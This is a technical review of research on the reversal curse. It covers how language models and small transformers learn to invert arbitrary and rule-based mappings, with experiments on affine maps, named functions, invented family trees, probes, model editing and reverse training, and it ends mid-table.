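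- **Shared names.** The more entities have a token in common, the more of them move whenever one of them does.

By this reasoning, a deeper network isn't necessarily better at inversion, even though it can represent more complicated functions. Zhu and colleagues' 48-layer model failed, which is consistent with this, but their 12-layer model also failed, so the result isn't evidence that depth was the problem.

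Overlap between names is harmful only when it is unrelated to the mapping. In an experiment on chaining two facts, Zhu and colleagues gave linked entities a common token, so that each chain had the form A7 → B7 → C7. The model could then go directly from A7 to C7 in chains where it had not seen that step. But the shared number adds a rule to an otherwise arbitrary mapping, so the model could answer by copying the number.

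### Predicting a representation instead of a name

Wang and Sun used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) to remove the inconsistency while keeping names. In a JEPA, an encoder turns one piece of the input into a vector, and a second network, the predictor, is trained to predict the vector of another piece rather than the next token.

For a fact about two people, the encoder reads the first name and produces a vector for that person. The predictor combines this vector with the relation to predict a vector for the second person. The training target is the vector an encoder produces from the second person's name. The model therefore represents a person in the same way whether they are the subject of a question or its answer. The model with one embedding per entity does this too, but here the representation comes from the tokens of the name.

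In such training, the encoder could give every name the same vector, and the predictor would then always be right without learning anything. The loss therefore has to keep the vectors of different entities apart as well as bring each prediction close to its target.

With this design, the model overcame the reversal curse. Wang and Sun describe it as the first to do so without specialised data augmentation, such as reversed copies of the training sentences, or non-causal masking, which lets a model use tokens on both sides of a gap.

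The result supports inconsistent representations as a cause, because the remedy targets them directly. But the test doesn't isolate that cause, since moving from next-token prediction to a JEPA also changes the loss and the form of the answer. The model now predicts a whole entity at once instead of producing a name token by token, and that alone may make the task easier.

Entanglement remains in the JEPA model because its encoder still computes every entity from shared weights. Wang and Sun improved generalisation further by adding memory layers that support disentangled representations. A memory layer generally holds a large table of vectors, and each input selects only a few of them, so the vector α is almost entirely zeros. If two entities select no entries in common, αᵀβ is exactly zero and an update to one does not change the other. For instance, if each entity selects 32 entries at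 random from a million, two entities would share an entry about once in a thousand cases.

The gain from memory layers is the best evidence that entanglement is a second cause, because these layers reduce the overlap between entities rather than the mismatch between reading and predicting. But they also add parameters, so part of the gain might have come from the model's greater capacity to memorise.

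Wang and Sun also applied the skill to large arithmetic problems, in which a model must work forward through many facts stored in its weights, combining them as it goes. Their model outperformed the frontier language models of the time, which received the facts as text and reasoned about them at length.

They present the two causes as conjectures that their experiments support, and see the design of models that learn such binding with "less human scaffolding" as an open challenge. Part of this scaffolding is information about which tokens make up an entity, which a model needs in order to predict the entity's vector. The experimenter can supply that information in an invented data set, but ordinary text doesn't mark where a concept begins and ends, and much of it doesn't describe a relation between two named things. A predicted vector also has to be turned back into a name, for example by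 comparing it with the vectors of all known entities. This takes much less computation than asking the forward question once for every candidate, but it still requires a list of candidates.

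## Inverting mappings that follow a rule

A bijection that follows a rule such as "add 14" takes far less information to specify than an arbitrary one, because every pair depends on the same number.

### How much there is to learn

Specifying one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. There are 97! permutations of the numbers from 0 to 96, so specifying a random one takes log₂(97!) ≈ 505 bits.

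An affine map modulo 97 multiplies by one number, adds another and keeps the remainder after division by 97:

y = ax + b (mod 97)

There are 9,312 such maps with a between 1 and 96 and b between 0 and 96, so specifying one takes about 13 bits. Each is a bijection because 97 is prime.

The inverse is another affine map. Take y = 5x + 14. To undo it, subtract 14 and then multiply by the number that cancels multiplication by 5. That number is 39, because 5 × 39 = 195, which leaves a remainder of 1. The inverse is therefore

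x = 39(y − 14) = 39y + 36 (mod 97)

For x = 20, the forward map gives 114, which is 17 modulo 97. Applied to 17, the inverse map gives 39 × 17 + 36 = 699, which is 20 modulo 97.

Two pairs are enough to find this rule. The pairs 20 → 17 and 21 → 22 give a = 5 and then b = 14, which determine the other 95 pairs and the whole inverse. In a random permutation, two known pairs still leave 95 possible partners for each remaining number.

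*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar comparison for adding two numbers modulo p. A full table has p² entries, or 9,409 for p = 97, while the rule is a single operation.

A short description doesn't guarantee an easy inverse, though. Multiplying two primes is a short rule, but the transformers in Papadopoulos et al. barely learned to undo it. Affine maps are easier to invert because the inverse is also a short formula, with coefficients that follow from a and b. To use that formula, a network needs a and b in a form that its other computations can use, and a procedure for computing the inverse from them. The forward loss rewards a network for finding a and b, but not for computing the inverse, 39y + 36.

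### Nineteen functions with meaningless names

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 19 simple functions of whole numbers, such as x + 14, x/3 rounded down, and x mod 2 (the remainder after division by 2). Each function's name was six random letters. Each training example was a few lines of Python that imported a function by this name and printed its value for one input between −99 and 98. The model had to supply the printed value.

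About half of the 96,000 examples gave plain input-output pairs, roughly 13 for each function and input. The rest used eight of the functions in combination, for instance by applying one to the result of another or by adding two results. No example gave an output and required the model to produce the input. Treutlein and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning ten times with new names and new data.

They then tested inversion by telling the model, for example, that qwyxbb(n) = −76 and asking for a possible value of n. The answer is −75, because this function subtracts 1. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

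The fine-tuned models could invert functions, and they beat the baselines on this test and the others. For most tests, the baseline is how often the model gives a question's correct answer when asked a different question of the same type. This guards against counting an answer as a success when the model just gives it often.

To check whether the model succeeded only because the functions were familiar, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned it on a second list of 20 functions that add or subtract constants of up to about 1,000. It could also invert these, including x + 883.

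### What counted as a correct inverse

Only 12 of the original 19 functions are one-to-one. The other seven send several inputs to the same output, and for these Treutlein and colleagues accepted any input that produces the given output:

| Function | Output in the question | Accepted answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x − 1 | −76 | −75 |
| x/3, rounded down | 6 | 18, 19 or 20 |
| x mod 2 | 1 | Any odd number |
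| The larger of x and −2 | −2 | −2 or any smaller whole number |

This scoring is fair, since the question asks only for a possible value, but it makes some functions very easy. For x mod 2, the model can repeat the number in the question, because 1 mod 2 is 1 and 0 mod 2 is 0. Repeating the number also works for x mod 3, for the larger of x and −2, and for the function that returns its input unchanged. For −x, applying the function again gives the right answer. So for five of the 19 functions, a model could answer every question correctly by applying the function to the given output, without inverting anything. Two more functions return only True or False, and about half of all whole numbers are correct answers to a question about them.

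The second list is better evidence because all 20 of its functions are one-to-one, and neither repeating the output nor applying the function again ever gives the right input.

It also makes memorised pairs a poor explanation. The inputs ranged from −1,999 to 1,998, which gives about 80,000 combinations of function and input. If half of the 96,000 examples were again plain pairs, each combination would have appeared as a plain pair 0.6 times on average, and about 55% would never have appeared as one. Even a model that could reverse every plain pair in its training data would not have seen the pair needed for most of the questions.

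### A learned rule, or knowledge from pretraining?

Treutlein and colleagues suggest two reasons why their models did not show the reversal curse. The models learned simple functions instead of arbitrary links between new entities, and they could use what they had learned about inverting functions in pretraining.

There is good evidence that the models learned rules. When asked, they could write correct Python definitions for most of the simple functions, although no training example contained a definition. Treutlein and colleagues also tested a GPT-3.5 model without fine-tuning, giving it up to 200 training examples in its prompt. It did worse overall than the fine-tuned models, and 200 examples helped little more than 10. They conclude that the fine-tuned models probably learn the rule during fine-tuning, rather than recalling stored pairs and working out the rule when asked, because the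 model is bad at working it out even with the pairs in its prompt. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompt test used a different version of GPT-3.5 with a longer context window.

But the models did not learn every rule equally well. They correctly defined x − 1 about 65% of the time and showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. They often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so they had apparently learned that the function adds a small number but could not state which one. They also had trouble with the functions that both multiply and add.

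Models that applied a rule well were only slightly more likely to state it correctly. In an Alignment Forum discussion of *Connecting the Dots*, one of the paper's authors compared how well each model predicted a function outside the training range with how often it defined that function correctly, and found a correlation of only about 0.16. One model got 82% of its out-of-range predictions for 1.75x right, yet its definitions included 2x, 2.8x and 3.5x. Good forward predictions therefore don't establish that a model has the rule in a form it can use for other purposes, so inversion has to be tested separately.

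Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 could already subtract a number it had just added, which suggests that its ability to invert functions comes from pretraining. A commenter in the same discussion argues that a language model internally represents a function such as x − 176 before fine-tuning, because it can discuss the function when someone mentions it. On this view, fine-tuning only connects the new name to the existing representation, and everything the model can then do with the function, including inverting it, comes from pretraining.

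*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) supports this view. It trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations, instead of fine-tuning the model's weights. For the Functions task, the vector was added only at the tokens of the function's name. Such vectors could produce the same kind of generalisation as fine-tuning. A fixed vector can indicate which function a name stands for, but it could hardly contain a procedure for inverting that function. If steering is enough for inversion too, the procedure must already have been in the pretrained weights.

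Another reply in the paper's defense was that the models learned to predict outputs much more reliably than to answer other questions about the functions. Even if a model has the right representation of a function, it evidently doesn't automatically connect the function's name to it.

The two explanations are compatible, because a pretrained model needs both to learn the rule from the new data and to be able to invert it. Pretraining alone is not enough, since the models Berglund and colleagues tested were also pretrained and still showed the reversal curse.

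### Why this is not a reversed memory

The questions also differ from ordinary reversal questions because they contain the function's name, which appeared as an input throughout training. An ordinary reversal question such as lamp → ? contains the object, which the model saw in training only as an answer. When asked about qwyxbb, the model can go from the name to "subtract 1", as it learned to do, and then add 1 to −76 by ordinary arithmetic, without having to reverse a stored association.

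Describing the function and asking for its name would be a closer parallel to the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues included such a test, asking, for example, which of five names stood for x + 5, and the models could pick the right one. But the prompt listed all five names, so the model could go from each name to its function and choose the one that matched. Like other multiple-choice tests of reversal, this one didn't require the model to produce the answer from memory. A harder version would ask for the function's name, a string of six random letters, without giving any options.

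The result shows that a language model fine-tuned on one direction of a rule can then answer in the other direction. It is much weaker evidence that rules prevent the reversal curse for stored associations.

### The missing comparison

To find out how much the rule itself contributes, one would compare a rule with a random code while keeping everything else the same. The existing experiments fill three of the four cells:

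| | Random pairs | Pairs that follow a rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained model | Berglund and colleagues: usually fails | Treutlein and colleagues: succeeds |
| Small model trained from scratch | Zhu and colleagues: fails; Wang and Sun: succeeds with thousands of entities | No known test |

Even the two results in the top row aren't a clean comparison, because one uses sentences about people and the other uses Python. Neither function list includes a random table. A simple control would be to fine-tune GPT-3.5 on a shuffled list of the numbers from −99 to 98, using the same prompts and a name like qwyxbb. If the model could invert x + 14 but not the shuffled list, the difference would have to be due to the rule.

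For models trained from scratch, no published study appears to have trained only the forward direction of a modular, group or cipher mapping and then tested the inverse. Several come close:

- Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, trained small transformers on addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113. Subtraction undoes addition, but they tested each operation on new inputs to that operation.
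- *ILDR* (2026) includes division modulo 97, which undoes multiplication, and trains it directly as a task of its own.
- *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) trains a model to decrypt, with pairs of encrypted and plain letters in the prompt. The model therefore practises the inverse and never has to infer it from encryption.
- *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* likewise trains its small transformers on the inverse itself.

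Ramesh and colleagues had nearly everything the experiment would need. Their bijections form a group, so the family includes the inverse of every function in it. But they tested whether a transformer could apply several functions in a row, not whether it could invert them. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved that gradient descent can learn chains of hidden permutations efficiently when the training data include shorter chains, but their task also only applies the permutations forwards.

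A suitable experiment would have to withhold every reverse example of some functions, since even a few reverse examples of "add 14" could directly teach the model to subtract 14. One could give each of the 9,312 affine maps its own name, then train the model on most of them in both directions, so that it learns what an inverse is, and on the rest only forwards. One could then test the model on the missing inverses. A second run would replace the affine maps with the same number of random permutations.

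A network can reasonably be expected to learn to invert the simplest rules. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes addition modulo a prime as moving around a clock. On a clock with 97 positions, adding 14 means turning 14 steps, and the inverse means turning 14 steps the other way. A network that represents numbers like this could learn from the other functions that inverting means turning the opposite way, then apply that to a function it had seen only forwards. This wouldn't work for a random permutation, which generally doesn't move every number by the same amount.

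Multiplying by 5 modulo 97 turns a different clock, which arranges the 96 nonzero numbers in the order 1, 5, 25, 28 and so on, each five times the previous one. A map that both multiplies and adds combines turns of both clocks, so its inverse may be harder to learn than the inverse of either step alone.

The inverse test would be informative only after the network had begun to answer new forward questions correctly. Grokking is common on tasks like these, so a network may memorise the training examples well before it learns the rule. While it still relies on memorised entries, a structured mapping is no different from a random one, and a failure to invert it would not be evidence about rules.

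### When the rule is in the prompt

A model can also be given the rule in its prompt, so it doesn't have to recall the mapping. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a language model the Python code of a function on strings of digits and an output, and asked it for inputs that produce that output. The model could reason in writing before it answered. It had not seen the test functions in training, so it could not rely on remembered pairs. This tests problem solving, whereas Treutlein and colleagues tested what a model could do without written reasoning when the rule was stored only in its weights.

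Most of the functions were not bijections. One replaces each digit with the difference between it and its neighbour, ignoring the sign. The two-digit inputs 20, 31 and 13 all give the output 22, and the model had to find several such inputs.

Pang and Wang distinguish two ways of solving these problems. Derivation works backwards through the function. Suppose a function reverses a string and then adds 1 to every digit, with 9 becoming 0. Given the output 4071, derivation subtracts 1 from each digit to get 3960, then reverses the string to get 0693. Enumeration guesses complete inputs and runs the function forwards on each until one produces the given output. This is the same as asking a forward question for every candidate, and a four-digit string has 10,000 candidates.

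A solver can derive an inverse in different ways. *Select and Improve* (2026) uses problems in arithmetic modulo 11 in which arbitrary labels replace the numbers. In one example, an unknown number plus 3 plus 1 gives 3. One solution writes this as an equation, x + 4 = 3, and solves it. Another works backwards from the result, subtracting 1 and then 3. Both give 10. Either way, the solver first has to read the list of labels backwards, from label to number, so the problem contains a random bijection as well as a rule. The prompt includes both the list and the rule, so the solver can read the list backwards by finding the right entry.

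Pang and Wang used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, a program scored them by running the function on their answers, and training made the higher-scoring solutions more likely. The training problems used 18 many-to-one functions with outputs of four to six digits, and each problem required two answers.

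On six new functions of a similar kind, the trained model reached an accuracy of about 91% and used derivation in 85% of its solutions. Harder problems had longer outputs, more required answers or functions that change the string's length. On three of the four harder sets, the share of derivation fell below 50%. The model instead guessed whole strings, often until it ran out of space, although guessing was least likely to work on these problems. On the length-changing functions, its accuracy was 6%.

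Replacing half of the training problems with bijections helped considerably on the length-changing functions:

| Length-changing functions | Many-to-one training only | Half bijections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, main run | 6.0% | 25.2% |
| Accuracy, mean of three runs | 5.3% | 21.7% |
| Share of derivation, main run | 48% | 92% |

Accuracy on the familiar kind of problem barely changed. The gain is surprising in one respect, because a bijection problem has only one correct answer, while the harder problems require several.

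Pang and Wang attribute it to what training rewards. With the two-digit difference function and the output 22, 16 of the 100 possible inputs are correct, so a random guess succeeds fairly often. A bijection has only one correct input for each output, out of 100 candidates with two digits and a million with six. Finding the correct six-digit input requires about 20 bits of information. Each digit that the model derives supplies 3.3 bits, while a failed guess rules out only one candidate. Training on bijections therefore rewards derivation and almost never rewards guessing.

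They support this with a proof that reinforcement learning credits each step of a solution by how much it changes the chance of success. The proof applies to this type of training in general, so it doesn't show that bijections in particular favour derivation. Their experiments are more convincing on that point. Adding more many-to-one functions instead of bijections did not help, which is evidence against greater variety being the cause. Limiting the length of the written solutions, or forbidding certain digits, led the model to use derivation more often, as the explanation predicts.

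A language model labelled each solution as derivation or enumeration, and it agreed with human labels on 96 of 100 solutions. The criterion was generous, since anything other than pure guessing counted as derivation, and the labels don't measure whether a derivation is correct. The model trained on bijections used derivation in 92% of its solutions to the length-changing problems but got only about a quarter of the answers right.

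Raising the share of bijections to three quarters of the training problems did not solve this. The model then used derivation most often but was less accurate than with an even mixture. In a sample of problems on which the models disagreed, 32.8% of its solutions contained errors in carrying out the method, compared with 24.2% for the even mixture. In one case, the model set up the right equations for a six-digit output, solved the first few and then wrote down two wrong answers without solving the rest. It also sometimes gave fewer answers than the problem required, probably because training mostly on problems with a single answer had given it less practice at finding several.

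The figures depend heavily on the model. Pang and Wang picked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because the problems were at the edge of its ability. After the same training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on the familiar kind of problem, while the newer Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% after 20 training steps. Stronger models might abandon derivation only with longer strings or more complicated functions, or might never abandon it.

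## How models that infer inverse relations represent them

A network that learns fox → lamp and can answer the reverse question might store one record of the pair that it uses in both directions, or two records, one of which it filled in during training. Its answers look the same either way, so researchers have to examine its internal vectors or change its weights to tell which. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* does both. Dong-Kyum Kim and colleagues trained language models from scratch on invented families, then compared the models that could infer missing family relations with those that could not.

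### Families with missing parents

Each of the 1,000 families has ten members, who have the same middle and last names but different first names. Eight relations connect them: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. The training text states each fact in a bare sentence such as "Emily Scott Wall husband Curtis Scott Wall", which means Emily's husband is Curtis.

The models trained on all 36 facts for half of the families. For the other half, Kim and colleagues withheld the 12 facts about fathers and mothers and tested the models on them. For example, a model would train on "Jacob Scott Wall son Dalton Scott Wall" and then have to complete "Dalton Scott Wall father" with Jacob's name. This is close to a held-out pair test, because the families with all 36 facts show the relations in both directions.

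The models had 12 layers and about 206 million parameters. Kim and colleagues tried nine strengths of weight decay, from 0 to 6, with three random seeds each. All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. With weight decay below 1, every model did badly on the withheld facts. At higher values, some still failed, while others got nearly all the withheld facts right.

A weight decay of 1 is ten times the usual default. It may help by making training favour weights with a low nuclear norm, which is the reason Ma and colleagues give for why identity examples help. But strong weight decay isn't sufficient. The 24-layer network of Zhu and colleagues failed with weight decay that shrank each weight by 0.9% per step, while a weight decay of 6 at Kim and colleagues' learning rate shrinks each weight by at most 0.18%.

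Kim and colleagues compared failing models, which got under 40% of the withheld facts right, with successful ones, which got over 98% right. A model could score near 40% without learning to reverse relations. Each family has three husbands, who are also its three fathers, so a model that picked one of them at random would be right a third of the time.

### A relation as a matrix

To find out what a network's vectors contain, researchers fit a simple formula to them, called a probe. Kim and colleagues' main probe represents each relation as a matrix M. If s and o are the vectors the network computes for two people at the last token of their names, the probe's score for "the husband of s is o" is

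sᵀMo

This is a bilinear score, like the logit in Zhu and colleagues' simplest model. M is fitted so that the score is close to 1 for true pairs and close to 0 for false ones.

Transposing a single number doesn't change it, so for any vectors and any matrix

sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs

If M scores "the husband of s is o", its transpose gives the same score to "the wife of o is s", so one matrix is enough for both directions.

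A code that maps three animals to one another makes this concrete. Let fox → owl, owl → hen and hen → fox, and give each animal a one-hot vector. M then has a 1 where the row of an input meets the column of its output:

| M | fox | owl | hen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fox | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| owl | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| hen | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping rows and columns gives the transpose:

| Mᵀ | fox | owl | hen |
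| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fox | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| owl | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| hen | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In Mᵀ, the row for owl has its 1 in the column for fox. Multiplying M by Mᵀ gives the identity matrix, so the transpose is the inverse. This holds for every matrix with a single 1 in each row and column and 0s elsewhere, and so for every bijection from a set to itself.

Parent relations are different because every father in the invented families has a son and a daughter. The matrix for "father" would therefore have two 1s in each father's column. Its transpose correctly leads from a father to both children, but it isn't an inverse because it doesn't pick out one child.

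### Probe accuracy by layer

Kim and colleagues fitted the matrices on 1,250 people from 125 families and tested them on 125 other families. They also tried two simpler probes. The translational probe adds to s a fixed vector v for each relation, so that s + v ≈ o. The linear probe multiplies s by a matrix and adds a vector, to approximate the final-layer vector from which the network predicts the object's name. A probe that identified the family and the relation but not the individual subject would score 1/3, because each relation has three possible answers per family.

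| Probe | Successful models | Failing models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bilinear | Rises sharply in layers 6–9, with a peak above 95% | Low in every layer |
| Translational | Near or below 1/3 on average, but high for husband and wife | Low |
| Linear | Near or below 1/3 | Low on average, but high for some relations in a few models |

The paper is inconsistent about the bilinear probe's scores on failing models. In the main text, the failing models' probe scores are often near 1/3, but in an appendix their bilinear probe scores are near zero. A score of 1/3 would mean that the models' vectors still identify the family and the kind of relative, while a score near zero would mean that the probe can't recover even that.

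The translational probe is unlikely to work for parents. Dalton and his sister Colleen have the same father, so adding one fixed vector to each sibling's vector would have to give about the same result, which is possible only if the siblings' vectors are nearly identical.

The probe experiment used only families from the half with complete facts, for both fitting and testing. The matrices therefore describe relations that the network had trained on in both directions, not facts it had inferred. They still show that models able to infer missing parents organise people's vectors differently from models that can't.

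### Transposes and products

Kim and colleagues then checked whether the fitted matrices follow the algebra of family relations. They used the transpose of the "husband" matrix to look for wives, and did the same with brothers and sisters. In successful models this worked well in the same middle layers, and in failing models it worked in none.

This test adds little to the original fit. If A is the matrix whose rows are the people's vectors, and X is a table with a 1 for each true pair, the fit minimises

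‖X − AMAᵀ‖² + λ‖M‖²

where λ sets the penalty on large entries. The table for "wife" is exactly the table for "husband" with rows and columns swapped. Transposing every matrix in the formula leaves its value unchanged, so with the same λ the best matrix for "wife" has to be the transpose of the best one for "husband". The result would be the same for a network that stored the two directions in entirely separate weights.

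The test of products is more demanding. A father is the mother's husband, so the product of the matrices for those two relations should score fathers. Kim and colleagues tried four such combinations, and successful models again did well in layers 6–9. The fit doesn't guarantee this. Multiplying the two tables of true pairs gives approximately

X₁X₂ ≈ AM₁(AᵀA)M₂Aᵀ

whereas the test uses M₁M₂ without the AᵀA in the middle. The two agree only if the people's vectors are spread evenly over the directions that matter, so good accuracy here says something about how the network arranges those vectors.

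Even so, a probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the structure. If each person's vector records the family and a position in the family tree, a researcher could probably also fit a matrix for "mother-in-law", a relation the training data never mention. The bilinear fit also uses the vectors the network computes when a name is in its input. To answer a question, the network must output the name, and Wang and Sun propose the mismatch between these two roles as one cause of the reversal curse.

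### Whether an edit carries over to the reverse fact

Kim and colleagues tested the network itself by changing facts it had learned. For each of 50 wives per model, they fine-tuned the model on one sentence that gave her a new husband from the same family. They updated only the output weights of the MLP in a single layer and repeated the experiment for each of the 12 layers. After each edit, they asked the model for the new husband's wife, the children's father, and the new husband's son and daughter.

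Successful and failing models both learned the new husband almost perfectly. The change also carried over to the related facts in successful models, but almost never in failing ones. Successful models also kept more unrelated facts intact.

This is the paper's best evidence for a shared record. The fine-tuning sentence runs from wife to husband, the relation is one-to-one, and no training example states the new pair in reverse. A small calculation shows why sharing matters. Suppose a network scores the forward fact as sᵀMo, and training takes a step of size η that raises this score:

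M ← M + η soᵀ

The edit raises the forward score by η(s·s)(o·o). It raises the reverse score by the same amount if the network answers the reverse question with Mᵀ, but leaves it unchanged if the network uses a separate matrix N, even if N equaled Mᵀ before the edit. The probe would give the same result for both networks, but only the one with shared weights would pass the editing test.

In these data, a mother's husband is always the father of her children, so a new husband becomes the father of her existing children. This isn't true in real life, so the edit tests whether the model applies a regularity of the invented world.

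Across models, the best probe accuracy accounted for about 94% of the variation in how well edits carried over (linear fit, R² = 0.939). But if most models either succeed at everything or fail at everything, a line through the two clusters will fit well whatever the cause. Strong weight decay might produce both the bilinear structure and the consistent edits without one depending on the other. Edits also carried over best when Kim and colleagues changed layers 1–4, which come before the layers where the probe works best. They suggest that an edit has to act where the network is still building a person's vector. Removing the structure from the middle layers and repeating the edits would test more directly whether the edits depend on it.

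Pretrained models resemble the models that fail to infer inverses. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that most editing methods did not even raise the probability of the correct reverse answer. Putting the new fact in the prompt helped somewhat, but only while the fact remained there, and it sometimes led to irrelevant answers.

### What the gradients would have to look like

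Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, ask what a network would need for every small edit to a fact to carry over automatically to its reverse. A small change Δθ in the weights changes a fact's score by about φ·Δθ, where φ is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. For the forward and reverse scores to change equally for every possible Δθ, the two facts must have the same gradient.

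That doesn't have to erase the difference between the directions. Chang and colleagues first show that if a statement and its negation must also change by opposite amounts, the gradient splits into sums of products, each with one factor for the pair of entities and one for the relation. They then show in Theorem 2 that swapping the entities and reversing the relation either leaves both factors in each product unchanged or flips both their signs.

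In the toy code, the pair factor can be 1 for (fox, lamp) and −1 for (lamp, fox), and the relation factor can be 1 for → and −1 for ←. Their product is then 1 × 1 = 1 for "fox → lamp" and (−1) × (−1) = 1 for "lamp ← fox", so an edit to one carries over to the other. The product for the false statement "lamp → fox" is −1. A pair factor that ignored order would give "fox → lamp" and "lamp → fox" the same value, which is the "tall is John" problem of symmetric weights.

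Pretrained models show little sign of such an arrangement. In two Qwen3 models and one Olmo3 model, Chang and colleagues compared the gradients of facts with those of their negations. The cosine similarity should have been −1 but was about 0.85. An edit that makes a fact more probable will therefore often make its negation more probable too. Because this result is about negation, it is only indirect evidence about reverse facts.

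They prove that no such guarantee is possible for facts that follow from two others. Linking "the mother is b" with "b's husband is t" requires a function F that combines the gradients of two statements into the gradient of the statement that joins them with "and". Under their assumptions, F must be bilinear. Since "p and p" means the same as p, F(u, u) = u for the gradient u of any statement p. The negation of p has gradient −u, so F(−u, −u) = −u. But bilinearity makes the two minus signs cancel, so F(−u, −u) = F(u, u) = u. Then u = −u, so u must be zero, and no small edit would change the statement's score.

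Kim and colleagues nevertheless found that editing who a mother's husband was carried over to who her children's father was. This is compatible with the theorem, which only rules out a guarantee that covers every possible small change to the weights. Fine-tuning takes several steps in particular directions, and edits can carry over for those steps even if they would not for every other change.

### Other ways to find the missing father

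Success on the withheld facts is weaker evidence of inversion than success on a random code would be, because family relations constrain one another. The shared family name narrows thousands of people to ten, and the relation narrows those ten to three. Knowing that Dalton is Jamie's son and that Jamie's husband is Jacob is then enough to identify the answer. This still requires inferring a parent from a child, which no training fact in these families states directly.

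A network could also identify Dalton's father from positions in the family tree, without using any parent–child fact about Dalton. The invented families all have the same structure, with two older couples, a son of one who marries a daughter of the other, and the younger couple's two children. Dalton and his sister are both unmarried, which is true only of the youngest pair of siblings in each family. In the families with complete facts, the father of such a boy is always the one husband who has a sister. In the Wall family, that husband is Jacob, whose sister is Brenda, so a network that had learned these positions could answer correctly without reversing "Jacob son Dalton".

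The training text also makes the inference easier. Kim and colleagues put each family's facts in one document and shuffled them 1,000 times, so Dalton's name often comes before Jacob's even though "Dalton father Jacob" never appears. In the proofs about gradient descent, the object is never part of the input when the model predicts the source, but here the child's name often is. An experiment with isolated sentences and trees of different shapes would show how much the success depends on these aids.

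*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* found that accuracy on inverse relations depends heavily on the order of the names. Models trained on "A is the father of B" could answer "Who is the son of A?" with over 95% accuracy under the best settings, although no training sentence stated the inverse. In that test, A still comes before the answer, B, as in training. Accuracy dropped substantially when the order of the names was reversed too, so the models had learned that "father" and "son" are inverse relations without being able to go from B to A. Kim and colleagues' test does reverse the order, because the question names the child and the model must produce the parent.

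### Information that is hard to read out

A model that fails to give the reverse answer may still contain information about it. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* also tracked the probability of the correct answer across the layers of 12-layer models, using prompts containing "A is the father of B" followed by a question about whose son B is. In a model trained on 2,000 invented family graphs, the average probability of the correct name rose to about 15% and then fell in the last layers. With 10,000 or 20,000 graphs, the answer began to stand out around layer 5 and its probability approached 100% by the end. The weaker model apparently computed part of the answer but lost it before the output. Because the prompt contained the fact, this is evidence about applying an inverse relation, not about recalling a stored pair.

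*Chiral Symmetry Breaking in Transformers* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) similarly suggests that a model may sometimes store reverse information that is hard to access through ordinary text generation, according to its lay summary. The method adds a "structured readout mechanism" that makes the model's internal representations easier to use for reverse questions. According to the summary, this improved access to reverse facts on inverse-relation benchmarks in "a controlled retrieval setting".

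The word "chiral" in the title describes objects that differ from their mirror image, as a left hand differs from a right one. The title also refers to "adjoint" mappings, and the adjoint of a real matrix is its transpose. In the toy code, the transpose of the lookup matrix W maps "lamp" back to "fox", but the network's forward pass never uses the transpose. An added component that did use it could recover the animal without changing W.

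A model that has learned a bijection well plausibly contains the information needed for its inverse, since asking the forward question for every candidate already recovers the inverse. Better retrieval is weaker evidence that the model's own representations make this information accessible, because a readout with its own weights that trains on reverse pairs may learn those pairs itself. To rule this out, one would fit the readout on some pairs and test it on others, then repeat the test on a copy of the model that had never trained on the forward facts, where the readout should fail. Retrieval may also be easier than generation, because a system that ranks known names doesn't have to produce one.

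Better retrieval also doesn't imply that the model stores a single record for both directions. A readout could work with two separate records, and Coda-Forno and colleagues interpret their probes of models trained with other objectives as showing separate records.

Sampling more answers doesn't recover the reversed facts. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* fine-tuned a model on Berglund and colleagues' invented facts and sampled many answers to each reverse question, counting the question as solved if any answer exactly matched the correct one. The model still failed completely. If the correct name had been only slightly less probable than the wrong ones, some of the samples would have contained it.

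## Training objectives that also predict the input

A model that learns "fox → lamp" by next-token prediction is never trained to predict "fox" from "lamp". Several training methods rearrange the forward sentence or hide part of it so that the model is also trained to predict the animal from the object, without adding any facts. In the table, a question mark stands for a hidden token.

| Method | What the model reads | What it has to predict |
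| --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token prediction | fox → | lamp |
| Reverse training | lamp →, in text recognisable as reversed | fox |
| Masking | ? → lamp | fox |
| Masked fine-tuning | ? → lamp, then a separator | fox → lamp |

All of these methods can raise reverse accuracy well above zero. The model may have learned to invert what it knows, or it may only have been trained on the reverse direction too.

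### Reversed copies of the text

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once in reverse order. The model still predicts the next token, but in the reversed copy that token came earlier in the original text.

They tested this on a symbolic reverse task, which is a held-out pair test on an arbitrary bijection. It pairs 10,000 entities with 10,000 others at random, and each name consists of two, three or five code words. An eight-layer transformer trained on all the forward sentences, such as "a12 a64 has a feature b54 b42", and on half of the reverse sentences, such as "b54 b42 is a feature of a12 a64". The other half formed the test. The table gives the accuracy in percent:

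| What keeps its word order in the reversed copy | 2-word names | 3-word names | 5-word names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reversed copies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing (reversal word by word) | 95.8 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
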